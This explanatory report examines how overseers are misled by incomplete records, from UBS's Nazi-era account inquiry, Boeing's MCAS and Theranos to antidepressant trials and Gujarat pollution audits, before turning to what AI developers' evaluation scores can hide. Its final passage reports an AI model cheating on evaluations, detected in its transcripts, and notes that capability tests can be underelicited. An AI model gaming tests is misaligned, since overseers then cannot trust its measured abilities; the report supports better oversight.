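| January 21 | "500 documents", revised the same day to about 290 |
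| January 30 | About 150 documents |
| February 26 | Fewer than 300 documents |
| March 11 | About 23,000 pages, with another 1 million pages awaiting review |
| May 1 | More than 22,000 pages, with another 388,000 under review |
| May 20 | More than 27,000 pages |

Much of the confusion came from the word "document". UBS counted each scanned file as one document, even a binder of more than a thousand pages. At the February hearing, Karofsky compared fewer than 150 withheld documents with 16.5 million provided, or about 0.0009 percent. By May, UBS said it had provided 48 million pages. The 27,000 withheld pages were about 0.06 percent of that, which is still tiny but about 60 times the share in the February comparison.

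Neither percentage measures how much the missing pages matter. Barofsky testified that a single surviving card may be the only proof that a Nazi held an account. UBS says it is not withholding any documents from before the 1990s, even those attached to privileged files. If so, cards like Volk's should reach him. But he might still not see a lawyer's memo from the 1990s that describes a wartime record the bank has since destroyed. Credit Suisse destroyed about 1.28 million boxes of old records in 2016 and 2017.

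A privilege log, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it, would let Barofsky challenge particular entries without reading the documents themselves. His contract requires written reasons for refusals, but UBS had not given him a log by March 31, 2026.

UBS also refused some requests because of time. In February, Barofsky's team submitted seven more names, including two entities linked to an SS money-laundering network. AlixPartners estimated that investigating them might take two weeks. UBS agreed that the names were within scope but declined to search for them, citing a July 31 deadline it had set itself. It then refused to let Barofsky look at the records instead. It said he could note the gap in his report, after which the bank would decide whether to investigate on its own. It likewise declined to investigate 127 transfers at one German bank that showed signs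 of being forced transfers of Jewish clients' assets.

UBS had hoped a court would make it safe to share the privileged files. It asked Edward Korman, the judge who had overseen the banks' $1.25 billion settlement with Holocaust victims in 1999, to confirm that the settlement covered claims based on new discoveries. He refused in April because nobody had yet filed such a claim, and he called the possible lawsuits "hypothetical" (Insurance Journal, 2026). UBS then said it would keep the files confidential.

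The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026. UBS had turned down Barofsky's request for more time and told him to finish by the end of the year, according to Swissinfo's *US Senate pushes UBS for new details on Nazi-linked accounts* (2026). The inquiry had by then identified roughly 900 Nazi-linked accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Treasury opens review of UBS charter process amid Nazi-linked account probe* reported that Senator Charles Grassley had questioned UBS's US bank charter and accused the bank of failing to cooperate with his committee, an accusation UBS rejected. The Treasury's inspector general agreed to review how the government grants such charters and plans to report in September 2027, according to JNS's *Senate judiciary panel chair calls for probe of UBS bank charter*.

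Barofsky's contract gave him broader access than many monitors have, but he had no prosecutor or supervising judge to enforce it. UBS itself said in May that he was not a government-appointed monitor. His main recourse was to tell the Senate, and to say in his final report what he had been unable to check.

### Who may read the monitor's report?

Settlements often make a monitor's report confidential, so the public may see none of it even when the monitor has had full access to the company. The 2016 agreement with the Brazilian builder Odebrecht, for example, states that publication could expose business information, discourage cooperation and impede investigations.

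A case involving the British bank HSBC tested how far a court could override such secrecy. HSBC had accepted a monitor in a 2012 agreement with US prosecutors over money laundering and sanctions violations. In 2015, a man with a complaint against the bank wrote to the judge asking to see the monitor's report. The judge ruled that the report was a judicial record, which the public had a presumptive right to see under the First Amendment.

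HSBC, the government and several regulators objected. The government argued that criminals could exploit the weaknesses the report described. The Federal Reserve warned that bank staff would become less forthcoming, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned that other countries might stop admitting the monitor. In 2017, the appeals court in New York reversed the ruling. It held that judges have no general power to supervise how prosecutors carry out such an agreement, so the report was not relevant to anything the court had to decide and the public had no right to it as a court record.

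Another appeals court had reached a similar result in the AIG case in 2013, when a journalist asked for Cole's reports. A court had approved the settlement that required the reports but had not relied on them in any decision.

The Freedom of Information Act offers another route to a monitor's reports when a federal agency holds a copy. The German engineering company Siemens accepted Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, as its monitor after pleading guilty in a US bribery case in 2008. The news organization 100Reporters asked the Justice Department for his reports and sued when it refused. In rulings in 2017 and 2018, a federal judge accepted that exemptions for government deliberations and confidential business information could cover much of the material, but did not let the Department withhold all the material as a block.

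The public's right to read a monitor's report depends heavily on who receives it. The report may become a court record if a judge uses it in a ruling, and an agency that receives it may have to release parts of it. Barofsky's final report will go to UBS, so neither rule would apply unless a court or an agency also obtained it.

### Does confidentiality make people more candid?

Companies argue that overseers would learn less without these protections. Employees may admit mistakes to a monitor more readily if their words won't appear in a lawsuit, and managers may ask a lawyer about a suspicious payment sooner if the answer stays private. UBS's general counsel, Barbara Levi, asked what incentive any institution would have to examine its past if every discovery brought a threat of litigation (Free Malaysia Today, *UBS grilled on Capitol Hill over Nazi-era probe*, 2026).

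Credit Suisse's past supports her point about incentives. In 1997, the bank had a candid history of one of its predecessors, Bank Hofmann, almost ready to print, but it canceled publication, partly because it feared damages claims by former concentration camp prisoners. Protection from lawsuits might have brought the findings out decades earlier, but at the expense of the people with the strongest claim to compensation.

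The evidence that confidentiality makes people more candid is mostly such examples and predictions by companies, regulators and lawyers with a stake in the answer. The benefit probably varies with the kind of information a monitor needs. Filip could find the trees PG&E had missed without candid interviews, but a monitor trying to learn why employees ignored a warning depends much more on what they are willing to say.

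## How have divided records and edited reports misled overseers?

UBS told Barofsky that it was withholding files, but overseers often get no such notice. Boeing, Theranos, Facebook and Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi each gave an overseer material that looked sufficient but left out facts that would have changed the overseer's conclusions. Those facts were in another department, another room or an earlier draft.

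### Segmented records

Large organizations divide their records among units, computer systems, contractors and countries. This division can hide a problem even if every unit keeps accurate files and hands over all of them.

Suppose a company sells heaters through five regional offices, and each office normally gets one report of a fire per year. This year, each gets three. If fires occur independently, the chance that an office gets three or more in a normal year is

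1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 0.08.

The chance of that at a single office is about one in 12, so an inspector who visits only one has little reason to worry. Someone who combines the five files sees 15 fires instead of the usual five, and the chance of 15 or more in a normal year is about one in 4,400. Nobody at the company has hidden anything, and perhaps nobody there has added up the figures either.

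In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described "structural secrecy", the way an organization's ordinary structure keeps its members from knowing or understanding what other members know. The book examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite evidence of trouble with the seals in its booster rockets. Vaughan concluded that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Specialists worked on separate parts of the problem, and their reports became less detailed and expressed less doubt as they moved up the hierarchy. Like most overseers, NASA's safety staff also got much of their information from the engineers whose work they checked.

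### Boeing: one regulator, two groups

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether Boeing's 737 MAX met safety standards and how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need. Two groups with different staff and chains of command made these decisions. Boeing also had a separate team to inform each group.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they made its nose pitch up during sharp, high-speed turns. Passengers would not normally experience such a turn, but the airplane had to pass a test of it, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In June 2015, Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only in that kind of turn.

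Boeing later expanded the software's role. MCAS had worked only between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8 (60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound), but it could now activate from Mach 0.2, including at the low speeds around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA group responsible for safety standards about the change, but not the training group. In August 2016, the training group provisionally approved "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish in a few hours on a tablet. Training in a full-flight simulator, the alternative, would have cost airlines far more and made the MAX harder to sell.

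Boeing's own training team apparently did not yet know about the change either. Its chief technical pilot found out on November 15, 2016, when MCAS activated at low speed in a simulator he was flying. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case". A senior engineer confirmed the change.

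Two days later, the FAA's training group sent the team a draft of its MAX report, which determines what airlines must put in their manuals and training. The team did not correct the group's mistake. The chief technical pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS because it was "outside normal operating envelope", and repeated the request in January 2017. The final report, published that July, contained nothing about MCAS, and neither did the pilots' manuals.

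Boeing admitted all this in a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, which described the team's conduct from November 2016 as a conspiracy to defraud the training group. A company may accept the government's account partly to end a case, and the evidence about the chief technical pilot's intentions is weaker than the admission suggests. In March 2022, a jury acquitted him of fraud after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him. Whatever he intended, the training group believed that MCAS had a much smaller role than it did.

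The group learned the truth only after a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. MCAS had activated during the flight. In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

Telling the right group about the change to MCAS, a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, was not enough to make the FAA understand it. After the crashes, the agency set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the documents submitted to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had not updated some of them as the design changed, and the panel found them so "extensive and fragmented" that it was hard to tell whether the airplane complied with the rules. The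 FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees and knew too little about MCAS to judge their plans independently.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* is an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, it found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Those processes let each group do its own job without anyone checking whether the groups were working from the same description of the airplane.

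Several reforms addressed this gap as well as the software. The FAA's review (2022) covered three faults in MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activation, and how far it could move the tail. The panel recommended that the FAA bring together its safety and training work and receive a full account of the differences between related aircraft. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about new designs, including systems that can act without a pilot's command.

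The 2021 agreement imposed about $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation but did not require an independent monitor. Instead, Boeing was to test its own compliance program, which was supposed to prevent a repeat, and report to prosecutors at least every three months. In May 2024, prosecutors found that the company had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an effective program, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*. A later agreement with the department faulted Boeing for, among other things, not connecting its ethics and compliance program sufficiently with its safety and quality programs, which was another gap between departments.

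### Theranos: the laboratory downstairs

Theranos, a blood-testing company, told investors that its own small device could run any standard test on a few drops of blood. The company developed several devices but used only one, the Edison, on patients' samples. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), the Edison never ran more than 12 types of test. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

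Theranos kept these machines in two laboratories. The commercial analyzers were upstairs, according to testimony by Erika Cheung, a former employee, reported in MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*. The Edisons and some of the modified machines were in a laboratory called Normandy, which KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial* placed downstairs.

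When regulators inspected Theranos in 2013, its founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, had them follow a route that passed only other manufacturers' machines, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). Adam Rosendorff, then the laboratory's director, testified that employees were told not to enter a part of the lab called Normandy during a state inspection, according to MassDevice's *Celgene scientist testifies to failed partnerships with Theranos*.

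After their visit in December 2013, the inspectors cited Theranos for several problems, which the company said it had quickly addressed (Fortune, 2016). But fixing the problems they had seen could not show whether the Edison worked.

Many people inside Theranos knew more than the inspectors. Cheung tested patients' samples on the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014 and saw it fail quality checks at an alarming rate. Rosendorff took his concerns to Holmes and to the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. Boeing's training team could plausibly say at first that nobody had told it about the change to MCAS, but someone who plans a route to avoid a room knows about the room and probably has a reason for avoiding it.

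Protecting a trade secret might explain why a company kept visitors out of a room, but not why it let inspectors leave without knowing that the room produced patients' results. The claim about the inspectors' route comes from prosecutors, who cited trial evidence. No jury had to rule on it, because the charges concerned investors and patients. Juries convicted both Holmes and Balwani of fraud, although Holmes's jury acquitted her of the charges involving patients. The appeals court upheld the convictions.

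Employees exposed the gap. In 2015, Cheung spoke to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter and, around the same time, to federal laboratory regulators, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) arrived unannounced on August 25, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees laboratories, made an unannounced inspection that fall.

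An unannounced inspection did not guarantee a full picture. A 2021 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that the FDA's visit focused partly on the small tubes that Theranos used to collect blood. The agency made no observations at the company's Arizona laboratory. Holmes's lawyers later argued that FDA inspectors had made no findings about the accuracy of the tests. CMS had a broader remit and found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

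Theranos had stopped using its Edison device by July 2015, so CMS could no longer watch it produce patients' results. But the company still had quality-control records, which exposed the failures that the CMS report identified in tests run on the Edison. To get those records, inspectors needed to know which machines to ask about. Theranos later voided every patient result from the Edison.

### Facebook: testing the company's own description

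In 2012, Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about their privacy. The settlement required a privacy program and regular assessments of it by a qualified outsider. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

PwC worked from Facebook's own description of its privacy controls, a document called "management's assertion", and tested whether those controls were working. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that they were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

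During those two years, Facebook had learned that an outside developer had passed data on its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The public did not learn how large the transfer was until March 2018, when newspapers published an account from a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Facebook then estimated that it might have involved up to 87 million people. PwC could be right about every control it tested and still miss a danger like this, because Facebook had written the list of controls.

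The FTC sued Facebook in 2019. According to the FTC's later summary, the complaint accused the company of violating the 2012 order by misrepresenting users' control over their data, misrepresenting what it shared with others, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program. The complaint also alleged that Facebook enforced its rules for developers less strictly when a developer was valuable to its business. An assessor could not detect this from a written list of rules and penalties, and would have to compare what happened to different developers who broke the same rule.

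None of the three violations concerned lying to PwC. The employees who described the privacy program may not have known how colleagues treated particular developers, or may have known and left it out.

In the settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter assessments. The new assessor must independently gather facts, take samples and run tests, and "must not rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook management" (FTC, 2019). The order bans Facebook from misrepresenting anything to the assessor. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who briefs a committee of independent directors every quarter without management present, according to an FTC fact sheet.

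The order did not eliminate management assertions. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and its compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy program complies. In a statement supporting the settlement, the FTC's majority commissioners (2019) noted that a false certification would expose the signers to civil and criminal penalties. The order bars the assessor only from relying "primarily" on management's assertions, so the assessor may still accept some of them without testing.

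The consulting firm Protiviti did the first assessment under the new order and said it had not relied primarily on management's word. It found that Facebook had laid the foundations of a better program but that gaps and weaknesses remained. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reported that Facebook and the FTC redacted some details before publication. The new assessor was at least willing to report shortcomings, but the public can do little to check how it tested for them.

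### Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi: the sentence that changed

PwC also worked for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, a Japanese bank with a branch in New York. In 2007, the bank hired PwC to search its dollar payments for dealings with countries under US sanctions, such as Iran and Sudan. The bank would then give PwC's report to its regulators.

While PwC was searching the text of payment messages, it learned that the bank had told employees in writing to leave out details that would link a payment to a sanctioned country. If employees had followed this instruction, some of the payments PwC was looking for would not contain the words it was searching for.

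According to the August 2014 settlement between New York's Department of Financial Services and PwC, PwC wrote in a draft of the report that it would have used a different approach if it had known about the instruction from the start. The bank asked PwC to remove this statement, and PwC did. In the final version, which the regulator received in 2008, PwC wrote instead that the instruction would not have affected the completeness of the data. PwC also removed an English translation of the instruction, which referred to "enemy countries", and several questions it had earlier thought needed investigating.

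The final report still mentioned that a written instruction existed, but a warning that the search might be incomplete had become an assurance that it was complete. The regulator could have asked more about the instruction, but had less reason to because an outside expert had apparently considered the matter and found no problem.

In June 2013, the bank paid the Department $250 million because of an estimated 28,000 payments worth about $100 billion. The Department later discovered the changes to the report while investigating PwC's work. PwC paid $25 million, and its regulatory consulting unit accepted a two-year ban on certain work for banks the Department supervises. It also agreed to new procedures for handling conflicts of interest. In November 2014, the bank paid another $315 million for misleading the regulator about the report.

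Clients have a good reason to read drafts, since they can correct wrong dates and misunderstandings about their systems, and flag confidential details that do not belong in the text. A regulator who receives only the final version cannot tell whether the client corrected an error or removed a warning. PwC and the bank's employees had seen both versions, so they knew which had happened.

### Why structural secrecy and concealment look alike

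In November 2016, the FAA's training group still had an outdated briefing on MCAS from 2015 and had received no correction. The Boeing team dealing with the group apparently did not know about the change to MCAS on November 14, but it did on November 16. The group had the same information on both dates, so it could not have told from its files whether the team knew.

Evidence helps an overseer choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a firm is hiding something and a 90 percent chance that its departments have failed to share information. If both would produce the same incomplete file, then after reading it the overseer should still think the chance of concealment is 10 percent.

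The evidence that later distinguished the two came from private messages at Boeing, employees' testimony about Theranos, and a draft report at PwC. Firms do not normally submit such material to regulators. Investigators can compel some of it, but usually only once they have grounds for suspicion. In the Boeing and Theranos cases, two airplanes had crashed and thousands of patients had received test results by then.

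The two explanations can also overlap, because people who benefit from a gap between departments may have little interest in closing it. On November 10, 2016, five days before the simulator session, Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote about a possible change to a different part of the flight controls. He warned that telling the regulators about a new difference from the older 737 would be "a huge threat" to the training decision. He apparently did not yet know about the change to MCAS, but he already had a strong reason not to look for such changes.

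An overseer who treats every gap as deceit will often be wrong, and may make employees less willing to admit that a file is missing. But blaming every gap on disorganization gives a dishonest firm an easy excuse.

Overseers can ask for missing information before deciding why it is missing, and they can put the same question to several departments and compare the answers. A specific question will often produce the information if it was left out by accident, because somebody has the answer and no reason to withhold it. If it was left out deliberately, somebody must refuse to answer or mislead the overseer, which carries legal risks that staying silent may not.

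An overseer who relies on questions has to ask the right person. According to Boeing's admission, a member of the FAA's training group asked the chief technical pilot about the simulator flight shortly afterward, and he did not mention what the MCAS software had done. A week earlier, he could have answered honestly about the software and still been wrong. The engineers who had expanded it knew the correct answer on both dates, but they reported to a different part of the FAA.

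## How large is the error when only part of the record is seen?

Boeing, Theranos, Facebook and Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi drew attention because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how far a partial record usually misleads. To measure that, researchers need to compare the record an overseer or the public normally sees with a fuller or independent record of the same events. Such pairs of records are rare, but researchers have found or made them for antidepressant trials in the United States and pollution audits in India.

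### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

Doctors learn how well a drug works mainly from trials published in medical journals, but the FDA sees more. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug, and must specify in advance how it will measure success. It later submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyze. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the agency or switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the results.

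*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published journal articles. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers looked for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the drug's maker whether one existed.

The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. The other 36 had negative or questionable results:

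- 22 had no published article;
- 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive;
- 3 appeared in articles that agreed with the FDA.

The journals reported 51 trials, and 48 of them (94 percent) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51 percent of the trials were positive. Eleven trials appeared positive in the journals but not in the FDA's files. In each of them, the drug had failed on the measure chosen in advance, and the article highlighted a more favorable result instead. Nine of those 11 articles left out the failed measure.

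The drugs also appeared more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues calculated each drug's effect size, which is the difference in average score between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The overall effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was inflated by 32 percent. Every drug's effect size was larger in the journals, by 11 to 69 percent.

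Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the error came from missing trials. According to the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones, which included 27 percent of the patients. Weighting the two by patients gives the overall figure:

0.73 × 0.37 + 0.27 × 0.15 ≈ 0.31.

Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the published trials raised it further, to 0.41. Someone who checked every article against its original data could have corrected the second error but not the first, which was larger.

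Readers could not easily have spotted the gap from the articles alone. Researchers often look for missing trials with a funnel plot, which charts each trial's result against its precision and tends to look lopsided if small trials with poor results are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applied this check to the published data and found no lopsidedness for any of the drugs, even though 60 percent of the sertraline trials and 67 percent of the bupropion trials were unpublished.

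The comparison measures selective publication but doesn't show who caused it. Companies may not have submitted the unfavorable trials, or journals may have rejected them. Turner and colleagues also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so a few results counted as unpublished had probably been published. Each drug still beat the placebo when the researchers pooled all its trials, so the journals' error was in the size of the benefit, which matters to a doctor weighing it against side effects.

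### What changed with newer drugs

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Share of trials the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Share of the other trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
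| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

(The 11 percent is 4 trials of 37, a slightly different count from the 3 of 36 in the earlier paper.)

Reporting had improved, but unevenly. The journals and the FDA's files matched almost exactly for the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. But five of the six trials that remained unpublished had tested one drug, vilazodone. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files, so the journal figure was about 75 percent too high, as bad as the worst of the older drugs.

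Two failed trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in an article that combined them and reported a positive result. Combining them was not enough to produce that result, and the article also replaced the planned method of handling patients who dropped out.

The amount of inflation depends on which doses are compared. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the effect size was 0.33 in both records. But the FDA approves doses because they did well in trials, so this comparison leaves out many of the failures that someone might have wanted to hide.

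In the time between the two groups of drugs, leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials publicly before starting them, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think such rules played a major role in the improvement, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it about anyway.

### Gujarat: auditors whom the polluter hires

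A firm can also influence what an overseer reports by choosing the overseer. In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each mid-sized polluter hired and paid a private auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

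Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. The gap suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of these, chosen at random, they made four changes over two years:

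- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, in unannounced visits that usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

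The other plants kept the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

The auditors reported many plants as barely within the legal limit. For particulates, the fine matter in smoke, they put 73 percent of the plants in the usual system between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the limit, but the colleges found 59 percent.

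Readings can cluster just below a limit without any cheating. Plants might clean up just enough to comply, or a regulator influenced by industry might set the limit at a level that most plants already meet. But in either case, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who writes down a number slightly below the limit without measuring anything hides good performance as well as bad, so a plant that has invested in clean equipment gets little credit.

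Across all the pollutants, about 44 percent of the colleges' readings in the usual system exceeded the limit, compared with about 16 percent of the auditors'. A regulator relying on the audits would have seen around a third of the violations.

The plants may have caused part of this gap. They knew when the auditor would visit but not when the colleges would, so they could have run their pollution controls harder for the audit. That would not easily explain why so many readings were just under the limit, or why auditors charged less than the cost of measuring.

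The audits also missed the roughly three in ten plants that filed no report each year, and the new system did not significantly change this share. Duflo and colleagues found indirect evidence that especially dirty plants in the usual system were avoiding audits. If so, even honest audit reports would have made the industry look cleaner than it was.

### What the new system achieved

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued. For particulates, auditors still put 39 percent of plants just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' readings.

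The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the plants in the usual system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the usual system account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 percent of readings are capped.

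The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, which is consistent with how the regulator punished violations. When it acted on readings above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent when it acted on readings slightly above the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave other polluters.

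The experiment can't show which of the four changes worked, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, for instance, an auditor could collect the higher fee without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, which may be a sign that the bonus worked. But the timing was not random, so something else might have caused the jump.

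### Who chooses, and who pays?

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian towns must have their budgets audited, and mayors used to control who did it. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw but left the rules on auditors' pay unchanged. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so.

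Before the reform, 57 percent of auditors got a second term in the same town, and 7 percent shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures fell to about 1 percent. Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their net budget surplus by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent, mainly by collecting more property tax. The effects were larger where the old auditors had been more at risk of being influenced by the mayor.

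This supports the idea that who chooses the auditor matters even if pay stays the same. But the draw also brought in thousands of new auditors and removed the hope of reappointment, so it changed more than who chose the auditor. The study also measured towns' finances, not whether the audit reports were true. Vannutelli found larger effects with more expert auditors, which suggests a possible drawback of random assignment, because an outsider may be less biased but also know less about what to look for.

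The evidence on who pays the auditor is weaker. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when they had audited that factory before. These arrangements were not randomly assigned, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in other ways.

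### How far do the sizes carry over?

The antidepressant figures illustrate a general rule. If a firm leaves out a share m of its results, the average of what it shows differs from the true average by

m × (average shown − average hidden).

For the antidepressants, the error was 0.27 × (0.37 − 0.15) ≈ 0.06, which is the hidden share of the results multiplied by the gap between the disclosed and hidden averages. The same formula applies in any industry, but the share and the gap vary, and an overseer who sees only the selected results knows neither. A firm with few bad results has little to gain from hiding them, but a single hidden disaster can matter more than many routine failures.

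Even among 12 drugs for the same illness, reviewed by the same agency, inflation ranged from 11 to 69 percent, so an overseer can't correct for it by subtracting a third from the results a firm reports. Turner and colleagues say that similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs also found selective reporting, but less of it.

The Gujarat figures come from a market where auditors competed on price and their readings were seldom checked by a second measurement. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but believe that the conflict of interest exists wherever firms hire their own auditors. Its strength probably varies. A large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small environmental consultancy. It may also need years to learn a client's books, which would make it expensive to reassign auditors at random every year.

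Carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their own emissions, have a similar conflict. Giles and Coglianese (2025) wrote in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that more than 80 percent of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) described related research on 95 projects that auditors had approved. Two thirds of the auditors involved had missed flaws in the projects. The researchers picked projects that others had already accused of overstating their credits, so the result is weak evidence of how often auditors fail overall.

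The Gujarat experiment has a milder version of the same problem. Before it began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, and researchers who look where people already suspect errors tend to find large ones. But the error could be even larger where a firm holds the only record, because that firm has less reason to fear exposure. The journals gave a distorted picture of antidepressants even though the makers knew that the FDA held a fuller record.

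## What can an AI developer leave out of its evaluation results, and what can outside testing recover?

AI developers, unlike antidepressant makers, usually hold the only complete record of their own tests. They publish part of it, often as a single score.

### What a score leaves out

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60 percent on a benchmark, a standard set of 100 test questions. The table lists eight parts of the evaluation data behind the score and how the score could mislead a reader who doesn't have them.

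| Missing item | What the 60 percent could be hiding |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer tested a specially tuned version, and customers get one that scores lower. |
| Prompts and tools | The model had hints in its instructions, or a search tool that most users don't have. |
| Number of attempts | The model had five tries at each question, and one success was enough. A model that is right one time in six would then score 60 percent. |
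| Computing budget | The model reached its limit on 20 questions and might have answered some of them with more time. |
| Transcripts | The model copied 15 of its answers from a website and worked out only 45. |
| Grading rules | Each question had four options. A model that knew 47 answers and guessed the rest would score about 60 percent. |
| Discarded runs | The developer threw out 25 runs as technical failures, and the model got 45 of the other 75 right. |
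| Unreleased models | The company already uses a stronger model internally, and it scores 80 percent. |

Most of these examples make the model look more capable than it is. But developers also test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and on those tests a low score is reassuring. A developer can get a low score by giving the model a poor prompt, a single attempt and little computing power. This can easily happen by accident, because measuring a model's full ability takes work.

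The format of a test can also hide a dangerous improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI published a report on its model o3 that included a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The model had to pick one correct option for each question, and o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format, in which they had to identify every correct option. o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, a difference that the first format had not shown. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was not concealment.

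Transcripts matter because undetected cheating is scored as success. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating.

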